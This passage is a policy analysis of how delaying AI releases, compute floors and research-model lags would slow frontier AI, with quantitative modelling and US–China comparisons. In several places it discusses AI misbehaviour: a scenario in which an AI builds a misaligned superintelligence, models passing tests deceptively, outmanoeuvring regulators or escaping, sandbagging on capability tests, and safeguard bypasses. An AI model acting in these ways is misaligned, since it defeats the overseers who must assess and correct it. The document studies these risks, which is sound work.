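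So the delay ended at different times for different abilities. For most work, the public waited three and a half months, or about four ECI points at the recent average pace. Four points is probably too low, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. For hacking, Anthropic kept the restriction in later versions. In September it made Fable 5.1 generally available but limited Mythos 5.1 to trusted access programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). At the end of November, nine months after internal use began, it was offering Mythos 5.2 to verified government security teams, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

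The US government put export controls on Fable 5 three days after its public release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. The government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, and because the company couldn't check nationality in real time, it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models could find the same flaws, so the suspension probably kept little dangerous capability from attackers, while all users lost access to a much better general-purpose model.

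The order also covered foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. Some of the company's researchers may therefore have lost access to their newest tool, which a hold on public release alone wouldn't have caused.

From the start, the government asked OpenAI to slow the release of GPT-5.6. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reported on 26 June that only selected partners would get the model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". According to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026), GPT-5.6 was the first US frontier model to clear a government access process. The delay may have been longer than two weeks, since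 *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 goes public Thursday after US standoff* (The News International, 2026) dates the restriction from mid-June.

OpenAI didn't have to wait for approval to use GPT-5.6 Sol in research. It released Sol on the same day as Luna, a smaller model that Sol had helped to train, so Sol was probably helping to build other models before ordinary customers could use it.

Astra's delay is poor evidence of what delaying release alone would do, because it held back research as well as customers. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also pausing parts of its work on the model. The company's largest training run was already on hold, and OpenAI wrote that its stricter security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

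A developer can also skip a release. In late September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after internal tests found safety and alignment problems, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Until the next release, the public keeps using the previous model, no matter how much the developer's internal models have improved.

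### What the developer loses by waiting

A release delay could still slow research by reducing the developer's revenue, and therefore the compute it can buy. The developer could go on selling its older models, as Anthropic did while it withheld Mythos, but customers would pay less for them over time, and investors might lend less against future sales.

The delay could also free compute for research. In the running example, customers normally use 45% of the developer's compute. If they wanted less because the products were a year old, the developer could move some of that compute to research, unless a rule reserved it for customers. Moving half of the customers' share would give research 1.45 times its normal compute.

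The next table puts these effects into Gan's equation, using example inputs chosen to show how large an effect would have to be to matter.

| Effect of the release delay on the developer | Arrival of top-expert-dominating AI |
|---|---|
| Compute grows threefold in the first year, then fourfold a year | 1.3 months later |
| Compute doubles in the first year, then grows fourfold a year | 3.3 months later |
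| Less feedback from users makes research 10% slower throughout | 1.2 months later |
| Less feedback from users makes research 25% slower throughout | 3.4 months later |
| Half of customers' compute moves to research | 2.0 months earlier |
| Compute doubles in the first year and half of customers' compute moves to research | 0.9 months later |

Even if delaying public release halved the first year's growth in compute, it would set the frontier back by about a quarter as long as it set back public access. If the developer moved chips to research in response, it would lose less than a month of progress.

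The loss of user feedback is harder to quantify. Users try things that a developer's staff wouldn't think of, and their complaints show where a model fails. Stix and colleagues note that released models usually go through more rounds of testing, while a company may find an internal model's faults only when something goes wrong. But a developer's researchers use its models for AI research every day and see at once whether the code runs and the experiment makes sense, so the developer would keep most of the feedback that helps it automate research.

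Delaying a model's public release also slows other developers, who could otherwise use the model for their own AI research or train their models on its outputs (distillation). They lose both options for a year, so the delay slows them more than the leader. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the AI Futures Project's notes blog, says that speeding up rivals in this way is plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing models, but doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

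Developers can reduce that speed-up without delaying a release. Fable 5's classifiers also screen for distillation attempts and for work on frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train very large models. Anthropic says it doesn't want to help other developers build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. If the classifiers work well, rivals gain less from Fable 5's release, so delaying it would slow them less.

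### Does general ability need real-world use?

The losses could be much larger if AI can become generally capable only through wide use. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that AI can't become generally capable by improving itself inside a data centre. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.) Reed expects a shortage of data to slow the takeoff, and in this paper he explains why he thinks only deployment can end that shortage.

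His argument starts from the claim that AI systems become good at what they practise. A model could score better than Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to being able to practise law. Models are best at coding because programmers left behind billions of lines of code. For most other work, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of the steps people take to do it. For example, people have written plenty about how to negotiate, but there is very little data from which a model could learn to do it.

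Better algorithms might learn from less data, as Davidson expects, but Reed thinks that wouldn't help with tasks for which no data exists.

He also doubts that simulation can fill the gap. Researchers can't tell whether a simulated skill is improving unless they can check it against the real one. Even in coding, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. And some information exists only once people make choices. Nobody can know which product customers will prefer until they have had the chance to buy, so no simulator could contain the answer in advance.

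The most serious objection is that a model that could learn quickly after release might not need to know everything beforehand. Reed replies that an intelligence explosion can't happen in isolation, because researchers would need a wide range of real problems to find out which learning method works best.

This is a good argument about a sealed data centre, but a developer that delays releases by a year still has older models in wide use, and these keep producing data about law, medicine and business. It may also have partners using its newest models. It loses data on the tasks that only the newest models can attempt. At today's pace, those tasks are a fairly small part of the whole. In the running example their share would grow quickly, because by month 18 the public's model is behind the developer's best by 90% of the range, and watching people use it would reveal little about the best system.

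The effect also depends on the milestone. Automated Coder mainly needs coding skill, which Reed accepts is the easy case, while top-expert-dominating AI also needs skills that he thinks the data is missing for. If he is right, a release delay would barely slow the first half of the takeoff but could slow the second half a lot, perhaps by more than the 3.4 months in the table.

The evidence from recent models is inconclusive. Mythos Preview improved sharply before any public use, but its most striking gains were in finding software flaws, which is still a coding task. A better test would be to track a withheld model for several months and compare its progress at coding and at something like running a business. If both improved equally fast, Reed would be wrong. He calls some of his own claims "bombastic" and accepts that companies could recreate parts of the economy for their models to practise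 in, though he expects this to be slow and expensive.

### Why developers might keep their best models

If developers need the public less than Reed thinks, some may choose to stop releasing their best models. Stix and colleagues expected this in 2025, mainly because AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers an AI company has. A company that could use its model to turn hundreds of researchers into the equivalent of tens of millions might gain far more from doing so than from selling access to the model.

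Competition is another reason a company might keep a model internal. Training a model costs a great deal and each answer costs very little, so the best model can take most of the market. If being first to AI as capable as humans matters that much, a company has a strong reason to deny its rivals a tool that would help them catch up. It might also stop publishing information about its progress. Stix and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence and which may never release anything it builds on the way.

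Others expect the same from the larger developers. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond extended the trend in release dates, which would mean a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027. In a post quoted by thezvi, he doubts that daily releases would make sense and suspects that new models will be "private by default" by then.

So far, the largest companies have behaved differently. Safety concerns or government orders caused the 2026 delays in the table, and Anthropic and OpenAI put models on sale within weeks or months. They still need revenue from customers to pay for their compute. But Fable 5's classifiers already produce part of what Stix and colleagues predicted, whatever Anthropic's motive, because Anthropic's researchers can use the model to build its successor and a rival's researchers can't. A company could restrict its models further while still appearing to release everything.

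The public would also know less about the risks. Stix and colleagues note that developers have weaker incentives to make internal models safe, since no customer sees them, and that safeguards often make a model less useful. An internal model might also have access to the company's code and chips, and even to the training of the next model. At the time of their report, nobody outside the companies oversaw any of this.

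### The case against delaying release alone

*Beware delaying public deployment* recommends against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal use. The post is mainly about two dangers: an AI with goals no human chose taking control, and a small group using AI to take control. It argues that in both cases the decisive moment comes before release. The model a company uses to automate its research shapes the goals of later models, so if those goals are wrong, checking the final product is too late.

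In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, for example, a model called Agent-4 takes over AI research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, a superintelligence that doesn't share its human developers' goals. By December, company and government leaders are deferring to Agent-5. Humanity dies only in 2030, but by then nobody can intervene.

The post gives several reasons to expect that even a careful regulator would fail to keep such a system from the public until it was safe. The system might behave well during tests to pass them, or outmanoeuvre the people deciding on its release. Competition would create pressure to release something so useful. The system could also escape, or someone could steal it.

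Delaying release also has drawbacks, according to the post. Governments and voters can't respond to abilities they haven't seen, and power becomes concentrated in the companies with the best models. Outside researchers can't study those models or use them for safety work. Sharing a model with selected partners would keep some of the benefits of public release, but the post's author thinks it would lose most of them. In the running example, people in month 18 would be judging AI by a system that had covered a tenth of the range, which supports the concern about public understanding.

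The obvious counter-argument is that criminals and terrorists could use a public model to help them build biological weapons or attack computer systems. The post accepts that delay probably reduces this risk in the short term, but considers the effect unclear over one to five years, because regular releases show people what the models can do and give more defenders access to them. In the longer run, most of the danger might come from new technologies that superintelligent AI invents. If so, the post argues, the most important factor is how well society has handled the takeoff as a whole.

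The answer also depends on the threat. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but a developer can make its model refuse dangerous biology questions without hurting many defenders. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders ask for much the same things. The post considers always keeping public models well behind the best private ones, so that defenders have better tools than attackers. This might work for misuse, but it would cost a lot of money and require great discipline. If the public models ever caught up suddenly, society would be less prepared than if they had improved in small steps.

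The post is least convincing about Mythos. It argues that Anthropic should have released the model soon after training because the risk of a global catastrophe was low. But a wave of new cyberattacks could do enormous damage without being a global catastrophe. Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. The company used part of the delay to build better safeguards, and doubled the number of staff working on them in the last month before Fable 5's launch. It could then release almost all of the model's general ability while holding back the most dangerous part. A short delay like this is much easier to defend than delaying everything for a year.

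The argument is stronger against rules that apply only at release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a transparency report before they release a new frontier model. The European Union's AI Act requires risk assessments and other measures for models trained with more than 10^25 operations before those models enter its market. The post's author worries that such rules could widen the gap between internal and public models, and that laws making developers pay for harm could too, because internal use rarely harms customers directly. None of these rules has yet caused a delay close to a year, and the author is "far from confident" that they do more harm than good. A release delay might also make later limits on internal use easier to pass.

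Under the post's proposal, companies would have to publicly release any model that can nearly or fully automate AI research before using it for their own research, which reverses the usual order. The rule wouldn't have covered Mythos, because Anthropic judged even the newer Mythos 5 to be well below its own engineers at AI research. A developer that chose not to release a qualifying model couldn't use it for research either.

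## Limiting the models and compute used for AI research

A regulator can slow AI research without stopping it by limiting the compute or the models used for it. In the illustrative scenario with an 18-month takeoff period, cutting the research share of compute from a half to a tenth delays top-expert-dominating AI by about 10 months. Restricting AI research to models at least nine months old delays it by about seven and a half months.

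### The AI Futures Project's four options

In August 2026, a week after the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, the AI Futures Project proposed four rules that the US government could impose on AI companies:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones.
2. Compute floors, which reserve a minimum share of each company's compute for certain uses. The group's example is 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable.
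3. A research-model lag, under which AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. A risk threshold. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would cap it at, for example, 1% a month.

The group would use the pause as a stopgap and then adopt the later rules on the list in order, because it thinks they are harder to run but better if a government runs them well. It recommends choosing the floors or the lag, not both. The proposals are tentative, and the group had spent only about a week on them.

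### How much time compute floors add

At full speed, the developer in Gan's scenario spends half its compute on making models more capable. With a research elasticity of 0.5, a rule that limits it to a smaller share x slows research by a factor of:

M = (0.50 / x)^0.5

Each milestone still takes the same total amount of research, and research capacity still doubles every 12 months. A milestone that would have arrived in month t at full speed therefore arrives in month:

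t′ = 12 × log₂[1 + M × (2^(t/12) − 1)]

For example, with a 25% share, M is 1.41. For the final milestone, the bracketed term is 1 + 1.41 × 1.83 = 3.59, so t′ is 22.1 months.

| Research share | Slowdown factor M | Final milestone arrives in month | Final lag in months | Capability in month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (full speed) | 1 | 18 | 0 | 1 |
| 25% | 1.41 | 22.1 | 4.1 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 2.24 | 28.2 | 10.2 | 0.22 |
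| 7.7% | 2.55 | 30.0 | 12.0 | 0.19 |
| 5% | 3.16 | 33.1 | 15.1 | 0.15 |

Halving the share of compute a developer uses for AI research, to 25%, delays it by only four months because compute doubles every six months. The developer always has as much research compute as it would have had six months earlier at full speed, so its lag can never exceed six months, however long the takeoff lasts. With a 7.7% share, the maximum lag is 16 months.

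As with a pause, the strength of recursive self-improvement does not affect the final lag. Raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.7 shortens the lag caused by a year-long pause, because the developer catches up faster, but it lengthens the lag at a 10% share from 10.2 months to 11.8.

The 10% row most closely matches the AI Futures Project's example. The example's floors leave only 5% for capability research, but the group assumes that the safety research will also make models more capable, by as much as putting another 5% into capability research would. In this scenario, that side effect shortens the delay by about five months.

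A safety floor by itself may cause no delay. The AI Futures Project suggests piloting a floor of 5–20%, and the developer in the example already spends 5% of its compute on safety. Raising this to 20% would delay no milestones if the extra compute came from customers, but would delay the last one by 2.1 months if it came from capability research. Gan finds that the better source depends largely on whether customers could use the research compute once the takeoff ends. If they could, finishing late would hurt them a lot, and taking compute from them now would do less harm.

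The lag also depends on how much of its compute the company spent on capability research before the rule. A company that normally spent 68% would finish 12.3 months late, instead of 10.2, if the rule limited that share to 10%.

A percentage cap also doesn't limit the total compute used for research. A developer held to 7.7% could regain its old research speed by obtaining six and a half times as much compute. A cap on the absolute amount of research compute would prevent this. If the developer in the example could never use more compute for research than it did at Automated Coder, it would finish about 14 months late, even though it wouldn't have to cut its research compute on the first day.

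### Why a nine-month model lag is not a nine-month delay

Under a research-model lag, scientists keep working and their compute keeps growing. They lose only the extra speed that the newest models would have given them. With a nine-month lag, research runs at this fraction of the speed it would have with the newest model:

10^−[F(t) − F(t − 9)]

The exponent is the capability the developer has gained in the last nine months, which is very little early in the takeoff. The next table shows the effect if the developer somehow stayed on the full-speed path.

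| Month | Newest model | Model allowed for research | Research speed, as a fraction of normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 18 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The developer wouldn't stay on that path, because slower research produces weaker models. The frontier then moves less in nine months, so the permitted model is closer to the newest one and the rule slows research less. When the equation includes the lag, the newest model is at 0.42 in month 18 and the permitted one is at 0.13. Research runs at 0.52 of the speed the newest model would allow, rather than 0.15. Top-expert-dominating AI arrives in month 25.6, 7.6 months late.

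Gan needs a lag of 21 months to get a delay of 12. The lag has to be this long because compute growth keeps speeding up the research whichever model does it. If researchers could never use anything better than Automated Coder, they would still finish in month 30, 12 months late. A 21-month lag is close to such a ban, because researchers must use models from before Automated Coder until month 21, and when they finish in month 30 they are using the model from month 9, which is at only 0.11.

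The delay also depends on how much research speeds up as AI improves. In this table, the full-speed takeoff stays at 18 months and the lag at nine months.

| Speed-up from better AI by the end of the takeoff | Final lag in months |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 3-fold | 4.3 |
| 10-fold | 7.6 |
| 100-fold | 11.5 |

The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development have little reason to oppose the rule, since in their view it would hardly slow progress. If they are wrong, the rule would slow progress most when progress would have been fastest.

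In early December 2026, a nine-month lag would let Anthropic's researchers use Mythos Preview, which the company's staff have had since late February, but not Fable 5.1, which has been on sale since September. The public would then have a better model than the researchers, the reverse of the usual situation. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, a nine-month lag amounts to about 10 points.

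Another version of the rule caps the capability of research models instead of setting a minimum age. The AI Futures Project thinks a permanent cap would be feasible within one country only if it were fairly high.

### Time gained early or late

The AI Futures Project tested the floors and the lag in its forecasting model, using the median assumptions of two of its members. The lag allowed faster progress than the floors at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. Gan's equation gives the same pattern.

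| Capability | Lag under a 10% research share | Lag under a 7.7% research share | Lag with nine-month-old models | Lag with 21-month-old models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.29 | 8.3 | 9.9 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| 0.49 | 9.4 | 11.1 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 10.2 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 12.1 |

A 7.7% research share and a 21-month model lag both delay the end by a year. But 11 of the 12 months of delay from the smaller research share come in the lower half of the capability range, while almost five months of the delay from the model lag come in the upper half.

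The AI Futures Project would prefer the extra time to come late, when smarter AI can help with safety research. The lag also delays when an AI could sabotage the research or pass its own goals on to the next model.

The floors do better than the lag in most of Gan's calculations. When each rule causes a 12-month delay and safety research works as well as the AI Futures Project's judgments imply, the floors cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 16%, while the lag cuts it only to about 68%. Much of this difference comes from the floors' extra safety research, not the timing of the delay. If safety research achieves nothing, both rules increase the risk because dangerous models are in use for longer, the lag by 17 percentage points and the floors by five.

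The lag cuts the risk by much more if safety research improves as compute grows, because late months are then worth more. In that case the lag cuts the risk by 36 points, though the floors still cut it by 71. So Gan's results give more support to the AI Futures Project's reason for valuing late months than to its preferred way of getting them.

### A risk threshold has no fixed lag

The AI Futures Project thinks a risk threshold would be the best of its four options if a government could run it well. A company could move quickly when it had good evidence that this was safe, and would have a reason to use safer methods even if they were less efficient. In the group's example, a threshold of roughly 1% per company per month lowers three companies' total risk from 75% to about 40%, which the group admits is still enormous. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once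 in a billion flight hours.

The amount of time this rule adds depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. Gan sets a somewhat looser threshold, about 1.6% per company per month, so that it delays development by 12 months if safety research works as well as the group's judgments imply. At full speed, the developers would cross that threshold in month 13. If safety research is half as productive, staying below it delays development by 25 months, and if it is a quarter as productive, by 52. (Both figures assume that full-speed development still carries a 75% risk.)

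A compute floor delays development by the same amount however well safety research goes, but the level of risk varies. A government that wants exactly one year of delay can therefore get it with a compute floor but can't guarantee it with a risk threshold.

The threshold also relies on the assessors' judgment. Companies would press them for lower estimates, and a hostile government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. That would be harder with a compute floor, which applies the same numbers to everyone.

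### Amodei's speed limit

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter research-model lag. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, first argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), for two reasons. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The other was the Hugging Face break-in. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly misaligned as those in the break-in but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

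Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment research. He says a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can act as agents and deceive people, so researchers have far more to study.

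He wants to limit the pace of progress without halting training. His September plan calls for outside evaluators to work inside every frontier company, democratic governments to help those companies coordinate the limits, and the United States to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in the evaluators.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for a US law, including a speed limit "to prevent full recursive self-improvement". After each frontier model, the developer would have to wait before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The other principles cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and pacing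 the frontier more generally.

Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days before using each new model "that advances the frontier of capabilities" for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). During the wait, Anthropic can still use the new model for safety research, and its staff can continue capability research with the previous one. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the wait may get longer.

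These waits are research-model lags, so the same equation gives a rough idea of their effect in the illustrative scenario.

| Waiting period | Final lag in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 14 days | About 3 weeks |
| 60 days | About 2.6 months |
| 90 days | About 3.5 months |
| 9 months | 7.6 months |

The short waits delay progress by more than their own length because capability rises so fast at the end of the takeoff. In the last 14 days at full speed, the newest model's capability rises from 0.86 to 1, so a model two weeks old would do research at about three-quarters of the newest one's speed. Early in the takeoff, the same wait slows research by about 1%. All these lags shrink if AI speeds up research less than tenfold.

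Häggström, a mathematician who wants AI development to stop, thinks the offer to keep each new model out of capability research for two weeks is far too small. To be optimistic, he assumes that Anthropic needs six more generations of Claude after recursive self-improvement takes off. Even if each wait stopped all research, the six would total only 12 weeks. He is right that this is tiny compared with the year or two Amodei hopes for. The wait is probably most useful as a trial, because a company that can't manage two weeks couldn't manage nine months.

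Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models. It moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security work by then. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security, and is now moving over 100 more. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

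More measures may follow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that OpenAI echoed Amodei's call for guardrails, but neither company has proposed slowing itself down by anything close to a year.

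### Research under another name

All these lag estimates hold only if companies follow the rules. A company under compute floors would have a strong reason to describe capability research as safety research, and the description would often be partly true. For example, methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could tell the two kinds of research apart, because the company knows far more about its own work than the regulator does.

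The next table shows how much this matters under floors of 70% for customers and 25% for safety.

| Share of safety compute that really advances capability | Effective research share | Final lag in months | Capability in month 6 | Capability in month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 15.1 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| A fifth (the AI Futures Project's assumption) | 10% | 10.2 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Half | 17.5% | 6.4 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
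| All | 30% | 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.52 |

By month 18, an auditor could easily tell whether a company had used half or a fifth of its safety compute for capability research, but in month 6 the difference would be very hard to detect. Even the ECI's 90% prediction interval for a new leading model spans about eight months of progress.

The AI Futures Project would address this by making companies publish the code and results of their safety research. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost but share the benefit with all its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat. Any capability gains it did publish, however, would speed up everyone. A regulator might then see every company improving faster than its research share should allow, with no single company standing out.

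Publication could also make the safety research worse, because companies might keep their best code and methods out of it to avoid revealing them. The group would allow some exceptions and start with a floor of about 5%, low enough to be harmless even if companies spent all of it on capability. It would raise the floor only once the research was producing more safety than capability.

A company could also get around the floors by using customer work for research. It could sell compute to an outside firm that used it to generate training data, then buy the data, or it could train on its customers' conversations. If a seventh of the customers' compute went to research this way, the effective research share would rise from 10% to 20% and the lag would fall from 10.2 months to 5.5. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data. A company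 that broke the ban would probably improve most on the kinds of task its customers bring, so auditors could look for violations by comparing its progress on those tasks with its progress on others.

### Data generated in advance

A company that knew a limit was coming could use its compute beforehand to generate training data, such as worked solutions that its best model had produced and checked. It would then need less compute later to make the same progress.

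The effect on measured capability would depend on the rule. Under compute floors, the first models trained after the start date would be better than expected from the research share alone, and progress would slow as the stored data ran out. During a full pause there would be no new models to measure, so the effect of the stored data would appear only afterwards, as an unusually large improvement in the first new model. A regulator who looked only at the first few months of a floor might conclude that the limit was too loose and tighten it just before its full effect appeared.

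A model lag has a similar weakness. If a new model generates data and an older model later uses it for research, the company still gets part of the new model's benefit. Whether that breaks the rule depends on how the regulator defines AI research.

### What counts as AI research?

To enforce a model lag or a waiting period, auditors have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it is helping with AI research. Some cases are easy, such as a model that designs a new training method. It is harder to decide when the newest model doubles the speed of the software that runs models for customers. That work also helps AI research, because the company can use the same software in reinforcement learning, where the model being trained has to produce huge numbers of attempts at each task.

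The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to draw this line with practice. Ideally, it would exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but it would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. Alternatively, companies could be allowed to use the newest models for safety research only within the published safety share.

Anthropic's waiting period applies to research based on what it is "aimed at", and Anthropic decides what qualifies. The same experiment could be covered or not, depending on the researcher's purpose.

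A company that interpreted the rule too generously would be even harder to catch from its capability scores than one that relabelled compute. In the scenario, a developer that obeyed a nine-month lag would be at 0.20 in month 12, and one that ignored it would be at 0.29. The difference would become obvious only by about month 18, when the two would be at 0.42 and 1 and the developer that ignored the lag would have finished the takeoff.

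### Why auditors would need to be inside the company

If a capability score triggered stricter limits, a company might also cheat by training its models to do badly on tests of AI research, which is called sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving a model extra training on research tasks and seeing whether its scores jumped. They could also search the company's records for signs that it had trained the model to underperform. Private tests would be harder for companies to prepare for.

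Since capability scores reveal most violations late, the group would also give auditors about the same access as an employee, so they could check how the company used its compute. If the penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough. AI systems could do some of the auditing. Companies might accept AI auditors more readily than human ones because they could erase an AI's memory afterwards to protect their secrets.

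Part of this system already exists. Amodei's embedded evaluators are modeled on bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times. But the arrangement is voluntary, and METR can't fine the company or stop a training run. A rule meant to hold back a year of capability would need auditors whose findings had consequences. They would have to be in place before the takeoff began, because a year's delay under compute floors comes mostly from the early months.

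## When rivals do not slow down

When one developer slows down and its rivals don't, the slowdown produces two different lags. The developer's own lag is how much later its models reach a given capability. The world's lag is how much later anyone's models do:

world's lag = earliest arrival by any developer − arrival without the slowdown

In the illustrative scenario, if the United States pauses alone for 12 months at Automated Coder, the two lags are the same because China needs the full 12 months to catch up. American developers then resume and reach top-expert-dominating AI 5.2 months late. If the United States pauses for 36 months instead, China passes it in month 12. American models reach 0.10 on the capability scale 31 months late, but a Chinese model gets there after a delay of only 22 months.

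### Why a six-month lead could take a year to close

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months. But it estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that American researchers discovered. Chinese companies could also steal models or algorithms, since American companies can't yet keep out a determined state.

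Copying helps a developer less as it catches up. One that is far behind can train on the outputs of a much better model and use methods that others have already tested. Once it has nearly caught up, it has little left to copy and has to rely on its own research.

Gan turns this into a two-country model. The follower's capability, F_B, grows through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader:

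dF_B/dt = own research + δ × (F − F_B)

Here F is the leader's capability and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. In a simplified version, the follower's own research adds a constant amount, a, each month. If the leader halts when the gap is G, then:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG/a

The ratio u compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. If the follower was keeping pace until then, its distance behind the leader in months was G/(a + δG), so:

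catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

With no diffusion, the ratio is 1 and a six-month lead lasts six months. For a six-month lead to last 12 months, u has to be 3.9, which means diffusion supplied 80% of the follower's progress. The share would be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead.

In the full version, compute grows and better AI speeds up research in both countries. Diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. After the leader halts, the follower closes 61% of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six.

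| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Six-month lead, 12 months to catch up | The AI Futures Project's judgments, which Gan uses as inputs |
| Compute doubles every six months in both countries, research elasticity of 0.5 | Gan's assumptions |
| Diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month | Gan's fit to the lead and the catch-up time |
| 81% of initial progress comes from diffusion | Implied by the fit, not measured |
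| Catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a 12-month joint pause and 5.7 after 24 months | Calculated from the fitted model |

The model therefore can't confirm the 12-month estimate, because Gan put it in at the start.

### What if China needs to copy less?

The fit also implies that China's own research moves only as fast as it would with 1.7% of American research compute, which looks low. Epoch AI's speculative estimates for 2025 models suggest that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max used 23% as much training compute as OpenAI's GPT-5 and 3% as much as xAI's Grok 4. Single training runs are a poor measure of a whole country's research compute, but these estimates suggest that China could do more by itself than the fit implies.

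Gan also calculates how quickly China would catch up if it had more compute and copied less. The last two columns of the next table show the world's lag at top-expert-dominating AI, calculated by extending the same equations. China starts six months behind in every row.

| China's research compute, as a share of America's | Initial progress from diffusion | Months to catch a halted United States | World's final lag after a 12-month US pause | World's final lag if the US never resumes |
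|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 | 5.2 months | 30 months |
| 7% | 61% | 9.1 | 5.2 months | 19 months |
| 18% | 41% | 7.6 | 5.2 months | 13 months |
| 50% | None | 6.0 | 5.2 months | 6 months |
| 100% | None | 4.4 | 1.7 months | 1.7 months |

China's strength has little effect on the world's final lag after a one-year American pause. The United States would resume with four times its original compute, so it would finish first even if China took the lead during the pause, unless China had more than about 56% of American research compute. But a Chinese lead during the pause could matter a great deal to both governments. In the third row, China would be ahead for more than four months before the United States resumed.

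This result depends on American compute continuing to grow during the pause. If it stayed level, the United States would finish in month 30, and China would finish in month 24 with half its original compute. However, American developers in Gan's model can't copy from China once they fall behind, and copying would help them recover.

### How far behind is China now?

Estimates of the gap in months mostly agree with the AI Futures Project's. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months on the ECI since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

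At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the index with 154.0 points, and the best Chinese model, Qwen3-Max, had 145.3. At 14 points a year, that gap is seven and a half months of progress. However, the uncertainty interval for Qwen3-Max is 13 points wide, or nearly a year of progress. The gap may now be growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

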